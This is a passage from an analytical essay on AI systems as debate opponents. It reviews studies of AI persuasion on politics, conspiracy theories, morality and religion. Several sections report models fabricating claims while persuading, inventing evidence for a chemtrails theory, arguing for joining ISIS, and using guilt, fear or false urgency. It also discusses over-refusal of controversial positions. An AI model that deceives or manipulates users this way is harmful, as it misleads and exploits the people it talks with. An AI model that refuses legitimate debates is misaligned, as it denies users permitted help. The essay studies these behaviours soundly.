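Making many claims is easier if some of them can be wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already found signs of this trade-off in much larger experiments, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points on average, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, was less persuasive than the plain instruction.

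The instruction to use facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, automated checks rated 62% of claims accurate under that instruction and 78% under the others. The checks agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would have an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

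The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but the result fits the idea that errors are a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because a model uses up its good evidence first.

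Participants in the 2026 contest were bad at noticing the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. The user in case C is therefore unlikely to spot an inaccurate murder statistic by intuition.

Most of the persuasion effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the later contest after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. But these participants had typically talked about each policy once, and many may not have thought about it again. Someone who debates their own faith with a chatbot every week might not return to their earlier views in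 the same way, and the researchers say repeated conversations still need testing.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A persuasive AI would be less worrying if true claims were naturally more convincing than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, for models with their normal safeguards.

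| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The models were allowed to lie except under the accuracy rule. Without that rule, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the newer models moved people further in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

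These participants had picked theories they were undecided about, so they could move either way and had no position to defend. That makes the comparison between the two directions fair, but it probably makes the effects larger than they would be for a user who starts with a firm view. Arguing for the truth also had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. Arguing against a theory produced more of the very large shifts. It also made people much less willing to share posts supporting the theory, while arguing for one made them only slightly more willing. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about how they rate their beliefs on a slider.

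The accuracy rule cut the effect of arguing for a theory by nearly two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against it. This is the study's most encouraging result, but part of the drop came from GPT-4o switching sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't. It often started by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It could do this by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering.

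Even without an accuracy rule, GPT-5.2 argued against a theory in most conversations when told to promote it, and lowered belief in it by 14 points. That is good when someone wants to spread rumours about chemtrails, but it would be bad if a user asked a debate opponent to defend the death penalty and got an attack on it.

Corrections also worked. At the end of the study, participants who had heard GPT-4o argue for a theory learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation went through the false claims. Their belief fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below where it had started. The participant with the chemtrails theory finished at 10%. However, the researchers measured this a few minutes later, and learning that the AI had misled them gave participants a reason to turn against the theory even before they heard the corrections. A debate opponent that has argued honestly for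 an assigned side hasn't misled the user, so asking it for the best replies to its arguments may have a smaller effect.

### Moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds the bot discussed the act, and in the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the act again straight afterwards and about two weeks later.

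The bot's hidden aim was to make participants more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. Twenty-six participants had ratings on both sides of 5. Their ratings of acts they had judged leniently rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Their ratings of acts they had judged severely fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings in the neutral rounds stayed at about 5.4.

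The bot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but many of them would have moved that way anyway. A person's rating on a given day is partly their settled opinion and partly noise. An unusually high rating probably includes some upward noise, so the person's next rating will tend to be lower. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If ratings averaged 5.5 and two sets taken a fortnight apart had a correlation of 0.75, acts first rated 7.5 would average 5.5 + 0.75 × 2 = 7.0 the second time, with no chatbot involved. On those made-up but plausible numbers, regression would account for the whole two-week shift towards leniency but less than half of the shift towards strictness, since acts first rated 3.2 would rise only to about 3.8.

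The flat average in the neutral rounds doesn't rule this out, because high ratings drifting down could cancel out low ratings drifting up. To check, Teng and colleagues split the neutral rounds by starting rating. Neither the high nor the low group moved significantly in the few minutes between the first two ratings, while the ratings that the bot had tried to change did. This answers the objection well, but only for the immediate effect.

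The evidence is weaker for the claim that the effect lasts. Over the following two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell on their own, while the ratings the bot had already lowered stayed about the same. The difference made by the bot was therefore shrinking, although the researchers interpret the stable ratings as evidence that the persuasion lasted. Testing their claim requires comparing the first rating with the last, for acts that started at the same level with and without persuasion. Their reply instead compares the second rating with the last. A repeat of the experiment could avoid this problem by randomly choosing whether the bot argues for a higher or lower rating.

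The paper's title also overstates what the ratings show. Participants' ratings of how bad it is to promote a relative or insult a professor moved by between half a point and a point and a half, and their views on punishment changed much less consistently. These shifts fall short of a change in anyone's moral values. The researchers infer that participants didn't notice the bot's aim, because they found it no less likeable or convincing than the neutral one, but people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

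In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned which moral view the chatbot argued for. They built one chatbot that argued from duties and rules (*deontological*) and one that argued from overall consequences (*utilitarian*). In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the bots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged them all again on their own.

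The measure they used scores utilitarian and deontological leanings separately, which an ordinary dilemma can't do. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other half, the benefits are too small to justify the harm, so both count against the act. *I* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first kind of dilemma, and *C* is the share they reject in the second. Their utilitarian leaning is *U* = *C* − *I*, and their deontological leaning is *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts when the benefits are small and 40% when they are large scores *U* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.8. This person cares about outcomes but usually refuses to do harm when outcomes don't decide the matter.

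Each bot strengthened participants' leaning toward the moral theory it argued from. After the discussions, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 1.0 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later the differences were 0.5 and 0.7. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than Teng's. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers rather than adopted a general principle.

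A second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests that the effect extends beyond the dilemmas. After the discussions, participants rated 11 policies that the bots had not mentioned. The deontological bot made people lean more deontological, and this shift was associated with lower support for most of the policies, including abortion rights and assisted dying, and with less willingness to vote for the death penalty. The utilitarian bot had no such indirect effect. These estimates come from a statistical model of how the bot's influence passed through people's leanings, and they could mislead if something else affects both those leanings and people's policy views. Still, a user in case A who finds Carruthers's contract theory convincing may well change their mind about issues other than animals, without having asked to debate those issues.

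Of the experiments on moral questions, a small one from Kobe University looks most like a requested debate. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over about two dilemmas. In the first, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the second, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants gave their answer, then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against it and read the argument aloud, knowing that an AI had written it. When they answered again, 32% reversed their judgment on the first dilemma and 37% on the second.

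People were more likely to reverse their answer if they had found the dilemma difficult and, in the first dilemma, if they were less confident in their answer. General trust in AI made no detectable difference. The study's design probably inflates the figures. Everyone saw a counterargument, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answer without one. An experimenter also sat with participants, reminded them of their answer and asked them to judge again. Unlike a user in a debate, participants couldn't reply to the argument.

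These experiments give good reason to think that an AI can influence moral judgments, despite how emotional and personal those judgments can be. But the researchers supplied all the dilemmas, so no participant brought a conviction of their own the way the users in cases A, B and C do.

### Religious belief

Researchers have hardly tested whether AI arguments change religious conviction. None of the experiments above measured belief in God, trust in scripture or commitment to a church before and after a conversation. Israelsen and colleagues measured how strongly models encourage or discourage a change of religion, but not whether anyone changes. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people use chatbots to test religious doctrines and treat the replies as a kind of logical authority. One person felt that the system was confirming conclusions they had already reached,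 and worried about how easily it could do so. These accounts don't establish whether the conversations changed anyone's beliefs.

The closest evidence may come from other beliefs that people hold firmly and share with those around them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) had AI models argue with US adults about conspiracy theories that the participants mostly believed strongly, at around 80 out of 100. In the second experiment, a full conversation lowered belief by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The effect was still about 7 points among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief, and about 10 among those who said the theory was very important to how they saw the world. Religious participants moved about as much as everyone else. An earlier study by the same researchers found that the effect had hardly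 weakened after two months, unlike the effects on policy views.

These numbers are not a reliable forecast for case B. A theory about the moon landing makes factual claims that an AI can rebut one at a time, and it rarely affects whom someone marries or whether they go to church. Religious participants were discussing conspiracy theories, not their religion. But nothing here suggests that a belief is immune to argument just because it matters to someone and their friends share it. A Christian who asks for the best case for atheism should probably assume that the debate could affect their faith, though no one can say by how much. The same applies to an atheist who asks for the case for Christianity.

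It is also unclear what a change in a rating would mean here. A believer's rating on a question about God's existence might drop from 95 to 85 with no change in how they live, or they might stop praying while their rating stays at 95.

### When the user has asked for the argument

The users in all three cases told the AI to argue against them, and knowing that it will might put them on their guard. Most participants in these experiments didn't know what the AI was trying to do, and many had no reason to expect an argument.

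In one condition of *Just the Facts*, researchers told 131 participants that they would debate the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. The AI had the same instructions as in the ordinary version. Belief fell by 11.9 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version. Telling people outright that the AI would try to persuade them also made no clear difference. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. The participants' instructions also still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", which doesn't fit a debate opponent, and participants hadn't chosen to debate or picked the side. The result is decent evidence that people can still be persuaded when they are told they are in a debate, but weak evidence that a debate they requested would change their beliefs as much as one they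 didn't.

There are several reasons to expect smaller effects when a user asks for a debate opponent. A user who told the AI which side to argue has no reason to take its word for it. They are also likely to argue back, and building a case may make them more confident in it, as it did for Schwardmann's tournament debaters. Users also tend to bring up subjects they already know and care about, and in Tamura's first dilemma, the less confident participants were the ones who gave way. Across the studies by Costello and colleagues on promoting conspiracy theories, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and people who ask for a debate opponent have presumably used chatbots before.

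There are also reasons to think a requested debate might change beliefs more. Someone who asks for the best case against their faith may already have doubts. They may also be unusually willing to change their mind, and in an earlier experiment that Costello and colleagues reanalysed, people who scored higher on this willingness changed their beliefs more. A requested debate can run for hours or resume every evening, while the median conversation in Hackenburg's contest took 14 minutes. The user may have told the AI not to go easy, and may feel that fairness obliges them to concede when they can't find an answer. Familiarity with the arguments may also do less to prevent persuasion than one would hope. In *Just the Facts*, people who had heard many arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as people who hadn't.

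One requested debate probably moves a settled moral belief by less than ten points on average, but this is only a guess, and an average can hide large changes in some people. In the ordinary version of the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by an average of 10.9 points, and about one in six believers ended up on the disbelieving side of the scale. A company that offers debate opponents to millions of people should expect some of them to change their minds completely, even if most change very little.

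### Why accuracy is not enough when the dispute is about values

The rule that GPT-4o should use only accurate claims worked well on conspiracy theories, partly because nearly all the theories were false. Accurate evidence mostly counts against a false theory, so a model limited to such evidence can offer less support for the theory and sometimes argues against it. A fact-checker couldn't show that the claim in case A, that animal suffering doesn't matter morally, is false. Carruthers's argument for something close to that claim contains hardly any claims that one could look up, so a model could present all of it unchanged under the strictest accuracy rule.

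AI arguments may persuade people even when they contain few facts, so they remain a concern. Lyu and colleagues tested bots that argued from moral principles, and the bots shifted people's views. In *Just the Facts*, a model that had to do without facts lowered belief by only 3.8 points, but its instructions also ruled out reasoning, counterevidence and alternative explanations. That left it with stories and appeals to feeling, so the experiment doesn't show what a careful argument from moral principles would do.

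An accuracy rule does more in case C, where it would keep out misleading murder statistics. But the opponent could still describe a real murder in detail, with the victim's name and age, and never mention anyone a court had wrongly condemned. Every sentence could be true, and the user may remember the description longer than the fact that the opponent selected it.

The rule could even do harm if a model applied it to values. In the conspiracy experiment, GPT-4o sometimes abandoned its side because the facts were against it. A model that treats "animal suffering matters" as just another fact might do the same in case A and start arguing for the user's position, believing it was only being truthful. The user would lose their opponent, and the model would have introduced its own view without being asked.

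It is similarly hard to judge whether a correction has helped when the belief is a moral one. After a conversation about chemtrails, a second model can correct each false claim, and if the user then believes in chemtrails less than before the conversation, that is plainly an improvement. A debate about animals may leave no false claims to correct. The model can instead offer the best replies to its own arguments, which may restore the user's original belief, as refutations did for McGuire's students. But restoring that belief is a success only if it was right, and there is no agreed answer on the moral status of animals to check it against.

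## Which positions, people and methods call for restraint

A company worried about debates changing people's minds could have its model decline certain positions, hold back with certain people, or avoid certain methods. Forbidding the model to argue against users at all would deny them the opponent they asked for. These limits deal with different harms. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates harm done by the process of persuasion, such as exploiting someone's fears, from harm that follows when the person acts on their new belief. Even honest persuasion can lead to the second kind. In the paper's example, good reasons convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Rules about method can't prevent that kind of harm, so a company also has to consider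 what the model argues for and who is listening.

### Positions that are dangerous to argue well

A view can be badly wrong without being dangerous to argue for. Someone persuaded that the Earth is 6,000 years old will probably not act any differently. But an argument for attacking strangers might lead someone to do it, harming people who never agreed to take part in the debate.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested which harmful claims models will argue for in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation has 600 topics in six groups of 100, from harmless opinions to acts that almost everyone condemns, such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking. The researchers told one model to persuade a user of a claim. A second model played the user, whose initial belief in the claim was at most 20 out of 100, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to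 persuade. The evaluation doesn't measure whether anyone would be convinced, partly because testing such arguments on people would be unethical.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but it refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade on around 30% of these topics, while o3 and o4-mini refused almost all of them. The judge agreed with human labels on 77% of a small sample from this group, so modest differences between models are unreliable. The gap between GPT-4o's persuasion and its direct help is too large to be a labelling error.

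Some companies have since closed that gap. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues report compliance rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of requests, but that fell to about 25% when the researchers set it to reason for longer. All three companies have released newer models since then. These results show that developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but that a more capable model won't necessarily refuse more of them.

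These simulated users stated a view without asking for an opponent, and somebody else had instructed the model to change it, which is closer to recruitment than to debate practice. A request from the user removes the secrecy but doesn't protect the potential victims. In one of the published conversations, the user says that violence doesn't solve underlying problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses that concern for underlying problems to argue for joining ISIS. Someone who wants to understand recruitment can learn this technique from an explanation, without having a model use it on them.

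The objection to any list of forbidden positions is that it will grow. In 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office, and Southern states punished people for circulating such writing because, they said, it would incite slaves to revolt. The people who banned it believed it was dangerous. The evaluation offers weak evidence of similar growth in what AI models refuse to argue. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for some merely controversial claims. By 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on claims that would undermine human control of AI, where refusals had been close to zero. Kowal and colleagues count this as progress. It probably is for covert persuasion, but a user who believes that humans should keep control of AI might reasonably want to hear the best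 case against that view.

Case A shows how easily a broad rule could forbid both sides of an ordinary dispute in moral philosophy. Suppose a company forbids its model to argue for any view that would lead to great suffering if it were false and people accepted it. If animal suffering matters, the claim that it doesn't could help to justify harming billions of animals, so the model couldn't argue for that claim. But some activists who believe animal suffering matters have broken into laboratories and threatened the people who work there, so the rule could forbid arguing for their view too.

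A narrower rule would exclude arguments that someone should seriously and unlawfully harm others. The model could give Carruthers's argument that animals have no moral claims of their own, but not an argument that the user should torture a neighbour's dog. It could defend the death penalty in case C, because the user is arguing about what courts should do. It could also argue to a pacifist that political violence is sometimes justified, a question philosophers have written a great deal about. Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty*, where he argued that a newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. So if the pacifist's next message names a politician and asks where he lives, the model should stop, even though it had good reason to take the position earlier.

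### People for whom a debate may not be a debate

El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message among the things that affect how easily someone is persuaded. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by AI, adds that influence is more serious when the person is vulnerable or the resulting action is hard to reverse. A model usually has none of this information unless the user mentions it.

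A fifteen-year-old who asks for the best case against God may have a school debate on Friday or be wondering whether to stop going to church. *From Doubt to Direction* (Mathews and Sarawgi, 2025) describes trying out religious and moral beliefs as a normal part of adolescence that becomes a concern if it causes excessive distress or disrupts the young person's life. There is little evidence about the longer-term effects of AI on teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. These findings are a reason to watch for distress, but they don't justify keeping arguments about God from everyone under 18. If the user mentions being at school, the model can still give them a strong argument, keep the session short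 and suggest discussing it with a teacher, a parent or someone from their church.

A debate can be harmful in a crisis even when the AI has the right side. Suppose someone writes that their life isn't worth living and asks the model to argue against them. The user might win. Each reply they rebut could seem like further proof that they are right, and a determined opponent would keep supplying more. Another user might say that life is worth living and ask for the opposite case. That could be a philosophy exercise or a sign of danger, and one sentence isn't enough to tell. In both cases, the model should step out of the role and ask how the person is, which a philosophy student could answer in a few seconds. If the person may be at risk, the model should drop the debate and help them contact a crisis service or someone who can be with them.

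Religious scrupulosity is harder to recognise. It is a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in which people excessively fear sin or immorality and try to relieve that fear with repeated prayer, confession or requests for reassurance. According to Mathews and Sarawgi, between 5% and 33% of people with OCD have it. Since 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives, this suggests a rate of roughly 1,000 to 8,000 people per million. A popular chatbot will therefore argue about religion with many of them.

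Someone with scrupulosity might ask the model to argue that a passing blasphemous thought was a sin, refute the argument, feel better for an hour and come back to do it again. The debate would then be a compulsion, which relieves distress briefly but tends to make the disorder worse. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI and found people using chatbots for reassurance, confession and help with decisions. One person said ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance, while another said a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions. The posts can't show how common either response is.

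If this user asks for the best replies after the debate, they may be seeking reassurance again. The standard treatment has people face what they fear without performing the compulsion and learn to tolerate uncertainty. Leaving an argument unanswered is not a substitute for that treatment, because a debate opponent isn't a therapist and has no plan for stopping the user from seeking relief in the next message.

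Asking about a diagnosis often won't help the model either, because up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States may be undetected. *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes a study in which language models identified OCD in written case descriptions more accurately than health professionals and clergy did. Those descriptions stated the symptoms, whereas a user may just keep asking the same question about sin. Repetition is still a useful sign, especially when it comes with distress and demands for certainty. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could stop answering repeated questions or pause after several hours. A theology student who keeps returning to one problem would find this irritating, so the model should first say what it has noticed and ask whether going over the argument again is helping.

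A person deciding now whether to leave their faith may need strong arguments more than anyone. But if the effects of arguments on faith fade as those on policy views did, someone could act while the effect is strongest and later return to the old belief. By then they may have told their parents, moved out or left a job at the church. If the user mentions an imminent decision, the model can argue the case they asked for, then offer the other side with equal force and point out that they needn't decide that night. The user may also want to talk to people who left and people who stayed.

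Ending a medical treatment can leave less room to change course. A patient who plans to continue chemotherapy might ask for the best case for stopping, and competent adults are entitled to consider it. The model can argue that a few weeks at home may be worth more than a longer time in hospital. It can't supply the patient's prognosis, which depends on test results and their doctors' judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", though the odds are the same. The model should give both figures, keep the argument about values separate from the medical facts, and help the patient prepare questions for the doctor. If the treatment is insulin, which some people can't safely go without for even a day, the model should not argue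 for stopping.

This restraint can be criticised as paternalistic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that an AI which steers people towards what it predicts is good for them may be practising a more insidious kind of manipulation. The criticism is fair if a model argues less forcefully with every religious believer because some have scrupulosity, or assumes that nobody with depression can handle an argument. It is much weaker if the model holds back because of something the user has said and tells them so, because they can then correct it if it is mistaken.

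### Persuasion, manipulation and what a user can permit

El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Philosophers have found the boundary hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The idea that manipulation must be hidden fits subliminal advertisements but not guilt trips, whose targets usually know what is happening. Nagging also wears people down without tricking them.

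The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy describe how citizens should try to persuade one another, not an exercise in which the listener assigned the side. Applied to debate opponents, they would rule out the practice altogether, because they forbid appealing to reasons the speaker doesn't accept. Claudia Mills's account of manipulation is more useful here. She says a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. The model in case A can reject Carruthers's conclusion while thinking his argument deserves a serious answer, but it would be manipulating the user if it slipped in an ambiguity it had noticed and hoped they would miss. A practical test is whether a thoughtful defender of the position, knowing what the model knows, would still offer the argument.

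Consent may make some of these tactics acceptable. Most people see nothing wrong with a film that plays on their emotions or a chess player who sets a trap. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) suggests that open manipulation may be ethical if someone makes an informed decision to undergo it, but questions how informed such consent usually is. Even a permissible tactic can be useless to a person who wants to judge a question better.

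Vivid examples usually help. Rowe's fawn makes it clear what a believer has to explain, and graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative even if they add no new facts. An example becomes a problem when it is used in place of evidence it doesn't provide. In case C, a detailed account of one murder can show why people think some killers deserve death, but it isn't evidence about whether executions deter murder. A user who asks for a strong case has agreed to hear such an account, but the opponent should use it only to argue about what killers deserve.

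An appeal to the user's own history can be one of the best arguments. If the user in case A has said they put down an old dog to spare her pain, a good opponent will ask whether they did it for the dog's sake or because they couldn't bear to watch. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, and think that fitting rational arguments to the listener can be part of a persuader's responsibility. But they warn that it also makes manipulation more effective, for instance when a system uses a person's known anxiety to frighten them. By default, the opponent should draw only on personal details the user has brought into the debate, not on those they confided in other conversations. If a Christian mentioned a son's death months ago, the opponent shouldn't raise it as evidence against God unless the user explicitly agrees.

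Flattery adds nothing a user would want from an opponent. Saying "Only an unusually honest person would admit that" rewards the user for conceding, whether or not they should have. Telling the user that their reply defeats the second premise may also please them, but it gives them information they can check.

A flood of claims is a problem even when every claim is true, and the user can handle it by setting a length limit. Some users will want the flood, such as those practising for American policy debate tournaments, where debaters often speak extremely fast so that their opponents can't answer everything. But a flood defeats the purpose for anyone trying to decide what to believe, because the arguments they had no time to examine may influence them as much as the ones they examined.

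False urgency is the least defensible of these tactics, since nothing about the existence of God requires an answer before the conversation ends. Case B is harder because some Christians argue that putting off a decision about God is dangerous, since anyone may die tonight. An atheist who asked for the Christian case should hear this argument. The model can present it and let the atheist attack it, but shouldn't pressure them by saying that this conversation is their last chance. Even that is acceptable if the user explicitly asks for it as a drill, perhaps to practise resisting a high-pressure recruiter.

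Ruling out such tactics may make an opponent only slightly less persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, they told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it the same kind of persuasive goal but didn't ask for those tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second, but the two conditions didn't differ significantly in how often the model changed people's beliefs.

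Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in belief change. The appeals didn't necessarily backfire, because a model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting. Making people doubt their surroundings and disparaging other groups were associated with more belief change, so not every manipulative tactic is weak. The instruction to manipulate also had a clearer effect in some of the finance and health experiments. For a debate app, the 8.8% may be the most practical result. A rule against deception didn't keep these tactics out, so the developer should name the ones the model should avoid.

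### One opponent in millions of debates

A limit that seems fussy for one user may make more sense when a single model debates millions. A human debater who favours one side affects a few people, and other debaters favour the other side. A widely used model could push everyone in the same direction, and even a small average effect could then change public opinion.

A debate opponent takes whichever side the user doesn't hold, so it moves different users in different directions. How far these effects cancel depends on who asks and how well the model argues. Suppose a share *p* of users start out thinking that animal suffering matters, and debates move them an average of *a* points towards thinking it doesn't. The remaining users move an average of *b* points the other way. The average shift towards "doesn't matter" is then *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*. This is zero if the two groups are the same size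 and the arguments are equally effective. If 70% of users think animal suffering matters and both effects are 5 points, the shift is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, so an opponent that argues both sides equally well still moves its users, on average, away from the majority view.

That may be a useful check on conformity, or it may weaken a majority that happens to be right. Even so, refusing to argue against the model's own view is a poor remedy. Suppose users are evenly divided and the model argues well only for the importance of animal suffering. It moves half of them by 5 points and the other half not at all, so average opinion shifts 2.5 points towards the model's own view. If the model argued well for both sides, the average would stay the same.

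Cancelling out also applies only to the direction of people's beliefs. If a model gets a murder rate wrong, it may repeat the error to everyone who asks for a defence of the death penalty, and opponents on the other side won't necessarily correct it. It may also give every Christian the same argument from suffering and every atheist the same passage from Paul, so that millions of people learn one good objection to their view and none of the others. Human opponents naturally use different arguments, but a developer would have to deliberately make the model vary its own. A dominant model's reach is also a reason to forbid few positions, since all its users lose an opponent at once when it refuses to argue for a view.

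## What the AI should disclose, and when

In case A, a model can tell the user that it is an AI, that it is arguing an assigned side, or that it actually thinks animal suffering matters. It can disclose any one of these facts without the others, and the effects on the user can be quite different, though people often call all of this transparency. European law only requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, which is probably the least useful thing to tell someone who has just asked a chatbot for a debate opponent.

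### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page says people must be told this by their first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

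The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that one prominent notice that a chatbot is an AI, given before the first interaction, will usually be enough. The Commission wants repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as long conversations with people in distress, but warns that people stop noticing banners they see all the time. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is. None of this requires a company to reveal which side its chatbot is arguing.

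Most experiments on arguments in text have found that an AI label has little effect on how persuasive they are. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans short messages by GPT-4o in favour of policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. This shift differed by 0.1 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

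Earlier work was more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human. But these ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changed people's minds. Labels do seem to work on pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in their implied claims by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. This difference makes sense, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas Carruthers's argument about animals is equally good or bad whoever presents it.

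People may still respond differently if they think they are talking to a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether it was described as an AI or a human. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a difference for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points among people who knew their partner was a chatbot, and by about 13 among people who thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

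Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would find a machine more neutral and less threatening. Their participants thought the supposed human was more neutral. The researchers suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, or have grown warier of chatbots. Either explanation would be a reason not to give an AI debate opponent a human name and face without clearly labeling it as an AI, especially in a debate about someone's religion.

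### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

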